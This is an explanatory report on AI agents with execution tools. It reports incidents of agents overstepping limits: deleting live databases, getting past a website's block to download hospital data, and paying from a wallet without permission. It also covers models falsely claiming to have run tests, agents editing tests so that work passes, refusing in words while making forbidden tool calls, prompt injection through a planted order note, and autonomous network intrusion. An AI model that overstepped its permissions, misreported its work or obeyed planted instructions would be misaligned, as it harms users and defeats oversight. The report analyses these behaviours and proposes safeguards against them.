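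The agent had no test database separate from the live one, its account had no restrictions, and nobody had to confirm the command. A filter that looked for words such as "delete" or "drop" would have missed it. The developer might also have missed the danger if the command had appeared in a chat, since `diff` sounds harmless. Text-only output would have helped mainly by making the developer fill in the database address.

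After a few minutes, the agent stopped, checked for damage and told the developer what it had done. Abdelwahab writes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and can make things worse. This agent did not, but only one person has described the incident.

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing its sources, reported that the finished edit of an entire season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* disappeared after the production company Mastiff let an AI agent onto its server. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, also reports that the programme director of the show's channel, TV4, said no AI agent had acted independently and blamed the deletion on the "human factor" and a backup that didn't work. The raw footage survives, but Mastiff has to edit the season again, and the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027.

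The programme director's statement doesn't make clear whether someone was using an AI tool at the time. The published accounts don't include the agent's task or the credentials it used. There is better evidence for the failed backup than for the agent's role, and the backup failure would have been just as damaging if a person had deleted the files.

### Agents that got past barriers

In the three database accidents, the agents had or found more access than anyone intended. OpenAI has disclosed cases in which its models got around controls meant to keep them out. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, included six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. By 16 October, its disclosure page listed 19 cases, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

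In one case that OpenAI rated critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from an unnamed government website that had at first blocked its request. In another, a model accessed and changed an organisation's internal systems while looking up public data. During a test, a third model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. In the most recent case, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

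The models in the hospital and wallet cases wrote in their reasoning that their actions might be unethical or unauthorised, and then took them. A written doubt or refusal doesn't block a tool call the way a permission check does.

Most of the 19 incidents took place in May or June, and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. Customers notice within minutes when an agent deletes a live database, but copying data leaves everything working, so the victim may not find out unless someone reads the logs.

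The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested that training may have encouraged this kind of behaviour, because a scoring program rewards cheating it fails to detect, just as a weak test rewards a wrong fix. The hospital case gives this some support, since the automated grader didn't consistently flag the model's conduct. OpenAI has since cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring.

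At least the hospital and wallet incidents seem to have come from OpenAI's training or testing, so they provide little evidence about how often customers' agents do anything similar. The problem isn't limited to OpenAI's models. The UK's AI Security Institute has disclosed that agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cybersecurity tests. Its later investigation concerned Anthropic's Mythos 5.

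Outsiders mostly know about such cases because organisations choose to publish them. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover incidents like OpenAI's. A company that publishes 19 cases may just be looking harder than one that publishes none.

### Text from outside can become a command

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone writes text for an agent to find, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction. It works because the user's request, the harness's rules and the output of every tool reach the model as text in the same context. The model has to identify which parts to follow, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

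Suppose the online shop's operations agent is investigating a failed order. It opens the order record, where a customer has written in the delivery notes that the full customer list must be emailed to a certain address before anyone retries the payment. The model will ignore the note if it recognises it as a stranger's text, but if it treats the note as part of the job, it may export the list and send it, using permissions the shop gave it for legitimate work.

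With text-only output, the worst immediate result would be a reply that recommends sending the list, which an employee would probably find strange. The attack does much more harm when the agent reads outside text and also has permissions an attacker could use. Coding and operations agents often meet both conditions. They can run commands, and they read bug reports, web pages, code comments and error messages, any of which may contain text from a stranger.

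The calculation for accidents underestimates the risk from attackers. An accident could affect anything, including files that nobody needs, while an attacker picks the action most useful to them and can try many wordings. If a planted instruction has a 1% chance of working each time an agent reads it, and agents read it 500 times, the chance that it works at least once is over 99%.

The one-in-100 rate is also invented. A measured rate would apply only to the model, harness and attacks in the test. Real attackers can change their wording after an attack fails, so an agent that resists every attack in a fixed test could still be vulnerable to a new one.

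### Attackers can use agents too

An attacker can also give a model an execution tool to break into a network. An attack takes many interdependent steps, so relaying them by hand would be as slow as in operations work. The check for success is also unusually reliable, because the attacker either gains access or doesn't. In the retry formula, f is therefore close to zero, and an agent can keep trying with little risk of stopping at a false success.

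According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help or a deliberately planted way in. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

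Defenders can use the same abilities. The institute has used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. But attackers and defenders won't necessarily gain equally. An attacker may need only one weakness and doesn't have to keep anything running. A defender has to repair each weakness without breaking the service, and repairs on live systems are still difficult for agents.

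### How common is the harm?

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells AI security products, so it benefits from an alarming number. Even a perfect count couldn't show how dangerous agents are without the number of tasks they carried out. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if they carried out a million tasks, and about one in 5.3 million if they carried out a billion.

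The count could be too low or too high. Companies have reasons to keep accidents quiet, and OpenAI's cases show that even a company with full records can take months to notice one. But an agent is convenient to blame, and a dramatic deletion attracts far more attention than the thousands of tasks that went well. Several of the best-known stories also began as social media posts by people who had just lost their data.

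People also delete important systems without AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. Up to 615,000 people may have been affected, and members couldn't see their balances for some time. UniSuper recovered because it also kept backups with another provider, a protection the television production evidently lacked.

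An agent should therefore be compared with a person doing the same work, alone or with advice from a text-only model. That advice can also do harm. Suppose the shop's server runs out of disk space and a model in a chat suggests a command that deletes the oldest files in a folder called `archive`. If the folder contains the only copies of last year's invoices and the developer runs the command, the invoices are lost, just as they would be if an agent had run it. The developer might recognise the folder's name and not run the command, but people who ask for help often don't know the system well.

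Nobody can tell from accident reports how often a model's output leads to harm. When an agent deletes a database, the harness's log shows which commands the model issued, but when a person follows bad advice from a chat, the server's log shows only that the person ran a command, so an investigator would probably record it as human error.

A controlled study could give the same operations tasks, on copies of a live system, to engineers with text-only advice and to agents with execution tools, and count the destructive commands in each group. It should also count completed tasks, because an agent that completes three times as much work with twice as many accidents does less damage per task if its accidents are no larger. An account-wide token like the one at PocketOS could make each accident much larger.

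## Do a model's words match what it does with tools?

A harness executes a model's tool calls and passes its prose to the user, but the ordinary agent loop doesn't compare the two. A model can therefore write that it ran the tests when it never made the call to run them, or decline a request in its prose while making a tool call that carries it out. Someone who reads only the prose will then be wrong about what happened on the machine.

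### Claims about runs that never happened

Suppose the shop's developer asks the text-only model whether its second fix for the date bug works. The model replies that it ran both tests and they passed. The fix is correct, but the model didn't run the tests, because it had no shell.

A model can write "I tested this" without having run anything. Developers who post a fix online often add that they have tested it, so a model trained on their posts is likely to end an answer the same way. Further training can reinforce this. If a grader sees only the final answer, "I tested this" may score higher than "I couldn't test this", whether or not it is true. A model trained with a code interpreter may also keep writing as if it had one when a company offers it without the tool.

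The research organisation Transluce tested an early version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, without a code tool (*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, 2025). The model often claimed to have run Python anyway, and in one conversation it said it had done so on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users pointed out errors in the supposed results, it tended to invent excuses, such as a copying mistake. Transluce suggested that part of the cause was missing information. OpenAI's system discarded the model's reasoning after each turn, so the model had no record to consult when asked how it had reached an earlier answer.

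It is hard to tell whether such claims are lies. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, a smaller model, to execute code exactly as written and report the result. They argue that on difficult requests like this, the model's written reasoning often shows deliberate deception. Other false claims look more like imitation of people. One user said o3 claimed to have spent a weekend on documents it had read in 36 seconds. A person might say that truthfully, but it makes the model look worse, so it would be an odd thing for the model to lie about.

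OpenAI defines a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions the model took, regardless of motive. This definition is enough for a developer deciding whether to trust a fix.

### How common are these claims?

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a safety report published with the model in 2025, compares GPT-5's reasoning version with o3. In three tests, the researchers gave the models tasks they couldn't properly complete. The table also shows how often an automated monitor flagged deception in a large set of conversations chosen to resemble ordinary use.

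| Situation | o3, deceptive responses | GPT-5, deceptive responses |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle the agent can't remove | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing tool that is switched off or returns errors | 61% | 11% |
| Question about an image that isn't there | 87% | 9% |
| Conversations resembling ordinary use | about 4.8% | about 2.1% |

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks like those in the three tests and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them, so its improvement on those tests is probably larger than its general improvement. In the conversations resembling ordinary use, the rate fell by a little more than half.

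The ordinary-use figures are also approximate. OpenAI estimated that, on an internal test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and the monitor caught 84% of deceptive conversations. If deception was more common in that set than in ordinary use, a smaller share of the flags in the last row would be correct.

Anthropic has published newer figures for prompts that call for a tool the model doesn't have. Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 26.0%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) reports a rate of 89.5% for the later Opus 4.7.

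Summaries of coding work have also become more honest. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models, reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. A rate of 65% suggests that the test used situations likely to provoke dishonest summaries, so it shouldn't be taken as the rate in everyday work.

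Anthropic screened 886 everyday sessions in which people used a near-final version of Mythos 5 in Claude Code. The most common failure, stating an unverified guess as fact, appeared 41 times. Anthropic used Claude to find the cases, so it may have missed some.

A model can become more honest about its own work and less honest in other ways. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had completed a task. But it was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew was false when instructed to, if it judged the harm to be low.

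### Checking a claim against the log

With text-only output, any claim by the model to have run something is false. An agent's summary takes more work to check because some of the runs did take place. The harness can log every call and its result in order, and a person or a program can then check a claim such as "both tests pass" in four steps:

1. Find a call that ran the tests.
2. Confirm that it came after the last edit.
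3. Read the exit code and the number of tests that passed.
4. Check that the command ran every test the claim covers.

The last call in the date-bug example meets all four conditions. If the agent had edited `dates.py` again after that call, the claim would describe a version of the file that no longer existed.

The harness has to write this log somewhere the agent can't edit. A log kept by the agent itself is no more reliable than the agent's summary.

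A log also shows when a model has invented the result of a call that was cut short. Claude Code can run several calls at once, and when one fails it may cancel the rest. Users have reported that Opus 4.8 sometimes made up plausible output for the cancelled calls, including a note that the command had succeeded. The log would show that those calls were cancelled, even though the summary gave results for them.

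A real tool call can mislead as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* includes using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources among the deceptive behaviours tested. A program that checked only whether the model used a tool would miss this, so someone has to look at what the call did.

Another approach is to ask the model. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to report afterwards whether it had followed its instructions. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in an average of 4.4% of all responses. If it had broken instructions in 20% of responses, for example, it would have concealed 22% of its violations. Confessions may help with things a log doesn't contain, such as why the model chose a command, but a log is better evidence of whether the command ran.

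Some agents do run the tests, but cheat to pass them. An agent could change the shop's test to expect the wrong date, or make the function return the right answer only for the date in the test. An agent that misunderstood the bug may also pass its own tests with a wrong fix, but that isn't cheating. OpenAI lists cheating among the habits models may learn in training, because an attempt that fools the grader earns a high reward. A log containing only the final test result would make a cheating agent look successful, so a reviewer also needs to see any changes to the tests and the code.

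### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model's statements about what it won't do can also be unreliable. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes explicitly promised never to use forbidden tools and then used them.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often models refuse a harmful request in their final message after attempting a forbidden tool call. It tested six models in February 2026 in six fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and infrastructure operations. Each field had four or five mock tools, such as one that returned patient records, and seven harmful requests. Two of the requests were worded plainly, and the other five used a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safety training, such as telling it to play an "evil confidant".

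The researchers also varied the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model. In the neutral version, they told the model to use its tools to help the user. In the safety-reinforced version, they added that it should check authorisation before any call and explain a refusal instead of proceeding. In the tool-encouraging version, they told it to call tools first and use all that were available. Including repeats and some legitimate requests for comparison, they collected 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 of them with harmful requests.

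Four measures describe each run:

- **TC-safe:** the model attempted no forbidden tool call.
- **T-safe:** its final message contains a refusal and none of the personal data planted in the tools.
- **GAP:** the run is T-safe but not TC-safe, so the model refused in words and attempted the forbidden call.
- **LEAK:** the model attempted a forbidden call, and planted personal data appears in its message.

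The next table shows the results for harmful requests with the neutral prompt. The last column is 100% minus the sum of the other three.

| Model | No forbidden call | Forbidden call and refusal (GAP) | Forbidden call and leaked data (LEAK) | Other forbidden call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 2% | 11% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 4% | 48% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 21% | 46% | 2% |
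| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 8% | 46% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 7% | 57% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 4% | 42% | 33% |

Five of the six models attempted a forbidden call on most harmful requests. Infrastructure operations was one of the two worst fields. With the neutral prompt, the models avoided forbidden calls in 21% of infrastructure runs on average, and even Claude avoided them in only 49%.

The safety-reinforced prompt raised the share of runs without a forbidden call for every model, to 95% for Claude and 73% for GPT-5.2, but only 38% for DeepSeek. Every model still had some GAP cases with that prompt. There were 219 in total, about 5% of the runs, and in 167 of them the model made exactly one forbidden call.

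A GAP rate of zero wouldn't mean that a model was safe. A model that never made a forbidden call would score zero, but so would one that carried out every harmful request without objecting, because it would never refuse. DeepSeek came close to the second case with the tool-encouraging prompt, where its GAP rate was 1% although it attempted forbidden calls in 50% of runs.

Counting only the runs in which the model refused gives a better measure of how far a refusal can be trusted. With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. Claude did so in 7% of its refusals. With the safety-reinforced prompt, the rate ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek.

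### How solid is the finding?

Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final message, which the model writes once it has stopped calling tools, so any refusal in these runs comes after the action. A model might open the patient records, realise what they are, and decline to pass them on. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that the query is already a violation. For an operations agent, the value of a late refusal depends heavily on what the call did. Refusing to share a file after reading it still keeps the contents from the user, but refusing after deleting a database comes too late to prevent the loss.

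Blocked calls probably inflate the count as well. In a third of the runs, a filter stopped forbidden calls and returned a denial. After a denial, a model will naturally write that it can't provide the data, which looks like a refusal. The published rates imply roughly 1,000 GAP cases, and the researchers classified 511 in the two-thirds of runs without blocking, so about half the cases seem to come from the third with blocking. Models do refuse in words after calls that nothing stopped, as they did in those 511 cases, but the overall rates overstate how common this is without a filter.

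The scoring program recognised refusals by matching patterns such as "I cannot", which could easily misclassify a message, but this seems to be a smaller problem. GPT-5.2, which was also one of the six models under test, served as a second judge and agreed with the program on 97.1% of the messages it checked. In 135 of the 140 disagreements, GPT-5.2 judged that the program had missed a refusal, so the pattern matching probably undercounts GAP cases slightly.

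The mock tools make comparisons between models harder to interpret. Among runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models was TC-safe only 11% to 24% of the time, and Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that the models are about equally unsafe once they start using tools. But in four of the six fields, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so a run with a call was very likely to fail however good the model's judgement was. Claude made no tool call in 74% of its neutral-prompt runs, and in those four fields, not calling a data tool may have been the right decision.

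The tools also had no access controls of their own, and some models seem to have assumed they did. In one infrastructure run, Claude identified the jailbreak in its reasoning and rejected the role it had been given. It then tried to read four production secrets, including a database password, reasoning that the tools' access controls would determine what was allowed. A filter blocked the calls, but the same reasoning would be dangerous at a company that relied on the model to refuse.

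Most of the requests used jailbreaks, so the rates don't describe ordinary customers. The models have also been superseded since February.

### Does blocking a call discourage the next one?

The filter reduced leaks for all six models. With the neutral prompt, the LEAK rate fell by 6 (Claude) to 31 (GLM) percentage points. The filter also removed personal data from the tools' output, so part of the reduction came from that removal rather than from blocking.

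The filter had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls. The share of runs with such a call differed by at most 4.5 percentage points with the filter on or off, and none of the differences was significant. Cartagena and Teixeira note that they could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 to 13 points.

But their design could hardly have detected a deterrent effect of any size. The model learned about the filter only when the filter denied one of its calls. By then the run already counted as unsafe, because a single attempt was enough. To test for deterrence, researchers would have to warn the model beforehand or count its attempts after the first denial.

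Cartagena and Teixeira leave models' behaviour after a denial to future work, but describe some early observations. Some models stopped, others kept trying with different tools, and in extreme cases a model falsely reported that it had completed the task the filter had blocked.

### Refused in chat, carried out with tools

A model may also refuse a request in chat but carry out a similar one when it has tools. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an earlier study in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people reworded the prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat.

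In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 2,304 prompts. They wrote each harmful or harmless request as a chat prompt without tools, an ordinary prompt with tools, and a prompt with tools and added pressure. They used fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it requested protected health data or left out a required approval number. Among the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, the "gap" is the share that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools.

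| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Gap, ordinary prompt | Gap, with pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen's gap was more than twice Llama's, a difference that chat scores alone would not have shown. Command R7B's low figure is less reassuring than it looks because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

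These gaps aren't comparable with the GAP rates in *Mind the GAP*, which scores a model's text and tool calls from the same run. Gupta and colleagues incorrectly describe that study as comparing chat prompts with tool prompts. In their own study, the refusal and the unsafe call come from separate conversations, so the user never sees the model contradict itself.

The tool prompts also named specific tools, while the chat prompts didn't mention tools at all. Models can respond differently to two phrasings of the same request even in chat, so Gupta and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the whole gap to the tools. Testing a second chat prompt with different wording would show how much of the gap is ordinary inconsistency between phrasings.

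### A weaker refusal signal

The researchers also looked for a cause inside the models. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for harmful chat prompts and for harmless ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". The further a prompt's activations lie along this direction, the stronger the refusal signal.

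The signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, all except Llama. In all five, a weak signal predicted unsafe calls fairly well. If you pick one run with an unsafe call and one without, the unsafe run has the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

The weakened signal seems to explain only some of the unsafe calls. When the researchers reset it to its level in the matching chat prompt, this prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, which had made few to begin with. Mostly, the models stopped calling a tool. At least 80% of the calls they still made were unsafe, so the signal appears to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

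It may not be purely a refusal signal either. Removing it from chat prompts made Command R7B, Mistral and Llama refuse less often, as expected, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more.

Cartagena and Teixeira propose that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the words. Consistent with this, GPT-5.2 sometimes hid sensitive details in its text while putting the real values into a tool call. But their safety-reinforced prompt reduced forbidden calls in every model, by 15 to 42 percentage points, so plain-language instructions do affect which calls models make.

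### Can training on refusals carry over?

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested this in *Before Retrieval Begins* with seven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model a tool that fetches a web page, a fixed address and 296 harmful requests. When a model called the tool in response to a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6% of the time. This is stronger evidence of a contradiction than a refusal in a final message, because the model had apparently not yet seen the page. But fetching a page does no harm by itself, and a model might sensibly read one before deciding what to do.

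The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. The training examples contained no tool calls. The table shows how often the models called the tool for harmful requests. The "after" figures are calculated from the reported reductions.

| Model | Before training | After training | Harmless requests with a call, after training |
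|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | about 28% | 95% to 99% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | about 30% | 95% to 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | about 51% | 95% to 99% |

In these three models, learning to refuse in writing clearly reduced harmful calls without stopping useful ones. In the other four, training also damaged ordinary tool use, so their results can't show whether written refusals carried over to tool calls. Llama-3.2-3B called the tool on only 80.7% of harmless requests, Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling it on harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls.

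Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, with a single recipe, and treat the result as a pilot. The three successes still show that what these models say is partly connected to the tool calls they make, but we can't tell whether the same training would work in a frontier model or with a tool that changes data.

### What safety tests miss when they read only text

Testing a model on harmful requests without tools can't establish how it will act as an agent. Grading only an agent's final message can also miss forbidden tool calls. With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused 266 times in its final message but made forbidden calls in 211 of those cases, and this kind of grading would have counted all 266 as safe.

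Reading only the calls can be just as misleading. In the experiment by Nawal and colleagues, Mistral-7B called the tool on 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models. But it often answered from memory instead, and 67.2% of its responses to harmful requests were harmful, the third-highest rate. A test has to grade the calls and the text together, preferably with the system prompt the company will use, since GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 16% of runs with one prompt and 73% with another.

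Anthropic tests harmful chat requests and malicious uses of agents separately, and a model that does worse on one doesn't always do worse on the other. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as those models did.

Even a complete refusal test covers only requests that a model should refuse. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing a routine task, so it had no harmful request to refuse.

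## How far should an agent's power to act be limited?

The harness and the systems around it determine what a model's commands can reach, so a company can tighten or loosen the limits without changing the model. The limits can range from letting the model only output text to letting it run any command with the user's full permissions and nobody checking.

### Advice without action

The argument over whether to let AI act at all is older than today's agents. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky criticised a charity that hoped to make a superhuman AI agent safe by giving it the right goals. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even if 100 of the world's best experts had checked the work, and proposed building "tools" instead. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, but lets a driver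 who dislikes it ask for another.

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating the action that would best achieve some goal. The agent then executes the action, while the tool displays it along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can keep the intelligence and leave out the execution. Such a tool isn't trying to bring anything about, so it has no reason to mislead its user.

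In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied a similar design, an "oracle" that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. One is that answers can influence events. A published election forecast, for example, can change how people vote, so a system rewarded for accuracy could learn to make forecasts that come true because people believe them.

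*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lays out a research plan, not yet a working system, for a "Scientist AI" meant to avoid this. The Scientist AI would build theories that explain its data and estimate how probable an answer is. Its training would reward accuracy about the data instead of pleasing people or achieving goals. It could avoid self-fulfilling forecasts by predicting what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist. It could also serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability of harm before an agent acts, and the harness would block the action if that probability was above a set limit.

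The most practical objection to text-only output is that people will carry out the advice anyway. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that people check a tool's answers less as they use and trust it more. A summary can also leave out the drawback that matters most to the reader. Checking gets harder as the advice gets better, since a developer who could verify a 300-line database script line by line could probably have written it. Requiring a developer who can't verify the script to run it adds delay but little protection.

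Gwern's second argument is economic. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a task takes, improving the model can make the task at most 1/h times as fast. Suppose a repair takes forty commands, the engineer needs 15 seconds to relay each one, and the model needs two minutes in total. The engineer accounts for ten of the twelve minutes, so even an instant model would make the repair only 1.2 times as fast. Removing the engineer would make it six times as fast, and a company whose competitors do this will feel pressure to do the same.

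He also argues that agents will be more intelligent because they can choose what to look at next, run experiments and get more data. An agent can always choose to only answer, so in principle it can do whatever a tool can. This is a good argument about ability, but it doesn't address safety, because the extra actions an agent can take include harmful ones.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool's best plan might be to use the tool itself as an agent, because it may be the most capable resource its owner has. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that developers can't simply choose to build a docile tool, since training a model to be more effective also tends to make it more driven.

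In response to the argument from competition, Karnofsky said that a programmer who releases an unsafe agent to get ahead of rivals is already ignoring conventional caution. He therefore favored security that stops people from launching such agents. He also allowed for a tool that collects data through a fixed set of safe actions, with more freedom as each kind of action proves reliable. Companies now do something similar with read-only access.

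Both sides were mostly thinking of systems far more capable than people, and the evidence on today's agents doesn't settle how far to limit such systems. In ordinary work, how much an agent loses without execution varies a lot. A coding agent that can still search and edit files loses little on most bug fixes, but an operations agent limited to text depends on someone to run its queries, so Gwern's argument is much stronger for operations work.

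### Looking without changing

Read-only access gives an agent most of what it would lack if it could only produce text. The database or platform itself rejects any attempt to make a change, so the limit holds whatever the model writes.

Being able to inspect a system can matter more than being able to change it, even when an agent's job is to make changes. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark called OperAID, in which an agent repairs faults in mobile phone network software. The agent could change the system in every condition, but adding read-only inspection tools raised its success rate from 11% to 61%. The benchmark has only three fault scenarios, so the exact size of the gain may not carry over to other systems.

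An agent with read-only access can still leak secrets. If it can read a settings file that contains a password and can also open web pages, it can send the password to a stranger without changing anything. The agent's account therefore has to prevent it from reading secrets as well as from making changes. The main drawback is that someone else has to make the repair.

### Showing a plan before applying it

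A dry run works out what a command would change without changing it. In the shop's failing checkout, it could go like this:

1. The agent writes the settings it wants into a file, including a limit of 20 database connections.
2. A planning program compares the file with the running system and lists the differences.
3. The engineer reads the list. It should contain one line, "connection limit: 5 → 20".
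4. A second program applies exactly that list, and refuses if the system has changed since step 2.

If the agent had also mistyped the database's name, the list would have a second line showing that the old database will be deleted and an empty one created. An engineer is much more likely to notice that line than a wrong letter in the command.

Databases allow something similar. An agent that wants to delete 48 test orders can run the deletion inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can cancel as a whole, and read how many rows it affected. If the answer is 48,000, the agent cancels the transaction and the orders are still there. (The deletion may lock those rows in the meantime, so this isn't free on a busy system.)

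Many network devices have a similar feature. An operator edits a "candidate" configuration, the device validates it, and the operator commits it. With a confirmed commit, the device restores the old configuration unless the operator confirms the new one in time, which helps if the change has cut off the operator's connection. Bracciale and colleagues included this kind of interface in their classification but did not test it with agents.

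The file-damage reports collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) show why it matters that approval requests list an action's effects. User review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports, and in 31 of those the user had approved a request that didn't explain what would happen. Approval requests usually show the command, but a routine-looking command such as `python3 setup.py` can run whatever code the script contains.

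A dry run shows which settings or data a command would change, but not what would happen as a result. A plan to raise the connection limit from 5 to 200 would look as harmless as the plan to raise it to 20, although the database can't serve 200 connections. Many commands have no dry run, and a command can be destructive even if its name sounds harmless, like the `prisma migrate diff` command that emptied a live database.

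### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

A sandbox lets the agent act freely within a closed area. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, for example, Codex can work in a read-only sandbox or in one where it may also write to the project's folder, and it must request approval for anything beyond that. If the agent deletes every file in a disposable container, the developer can start a new one.

A sandbox still doesn't contain everything. If it allows internet access, the agent can send data out. If someone puts a live password in it so that a test will pass, the agent can use that password on the live system. The agent's finished work also leaves the sandbox by design. A bug fix that deletes the wrong records will delete them on the shop's live site once a developer merges it, so someone still has to review and test the change.

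The main drawback of sandboxing an agent is upkeep, since even installing a package needs an exception. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

Narrow credentials serve a similar purpose on live systems, where the agent can't work on a copy. For the checkout repair, the shop could create an account that can read the checkout's metrics, set its connection limit to any value up to 50 and restart it, but can't touch the orders or the backups. A token with similar limits could not have deleted PocketOS's database.

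Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, concludes that an agent's blast radius depends on what it is able to do, and that a warning in its instructions doesn't reduce it. An audit should therefore start from the credentials an agent could find, not only the ones it was given. Jarmak also advises keeping the means of recovery out of the agent's reach.

Permissions can't capture everything a user wants. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. An agent allowed to edit a project's files can rewrite fifty of them to fix a bug in one. Narrower permissions would prevent some of this, but they would also stop the agent whenever a task needed an unforeseen operation.

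### A test on a simulated network

The pilot study by Bracciale and colleagues is one of the few experiments to vary the limits on an operations agent while keeping the model, task and budget the same. They simulated a network of about 25 machines carrying thousands of existing settings for many customers, and tested four ways for the agent to change it:

- a raw shell on the machines
- configuration commands only, with a saved copy of the settings to return to
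- the same commands plus a blocklist of destructive ones
- a service request in a fixed format, which ordinary software checks, carries out and reverses if it fails

One task was to set up a new service, with or without injected faults such as lost data packets. The other was to change an existing 25-site customer network by adding two sites, moving two and removing one. The table shows successful runs.

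| Interface | New service | Changes to existing network | New service, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shell | 4 of 20 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Configuration commands | 7 of 20 | not reported | 2 of 4 |
| Configuration commands and blocklist | 11 of 20 | not reported | 1 of 4 |
| Fixed-format request | not reported | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

On the existing network, the agent with the tightest interface, a fixed-format request, succeeded in all six runs, while the agent with a shell failed in all six. The difference is statistically significant even with so few runs. The shell agent typically got about 85% of the connections working before it reached its 40-step limit. It used about 375,000 tokens, while the fixed-format agent used 42,000 tokens and 3 steps.

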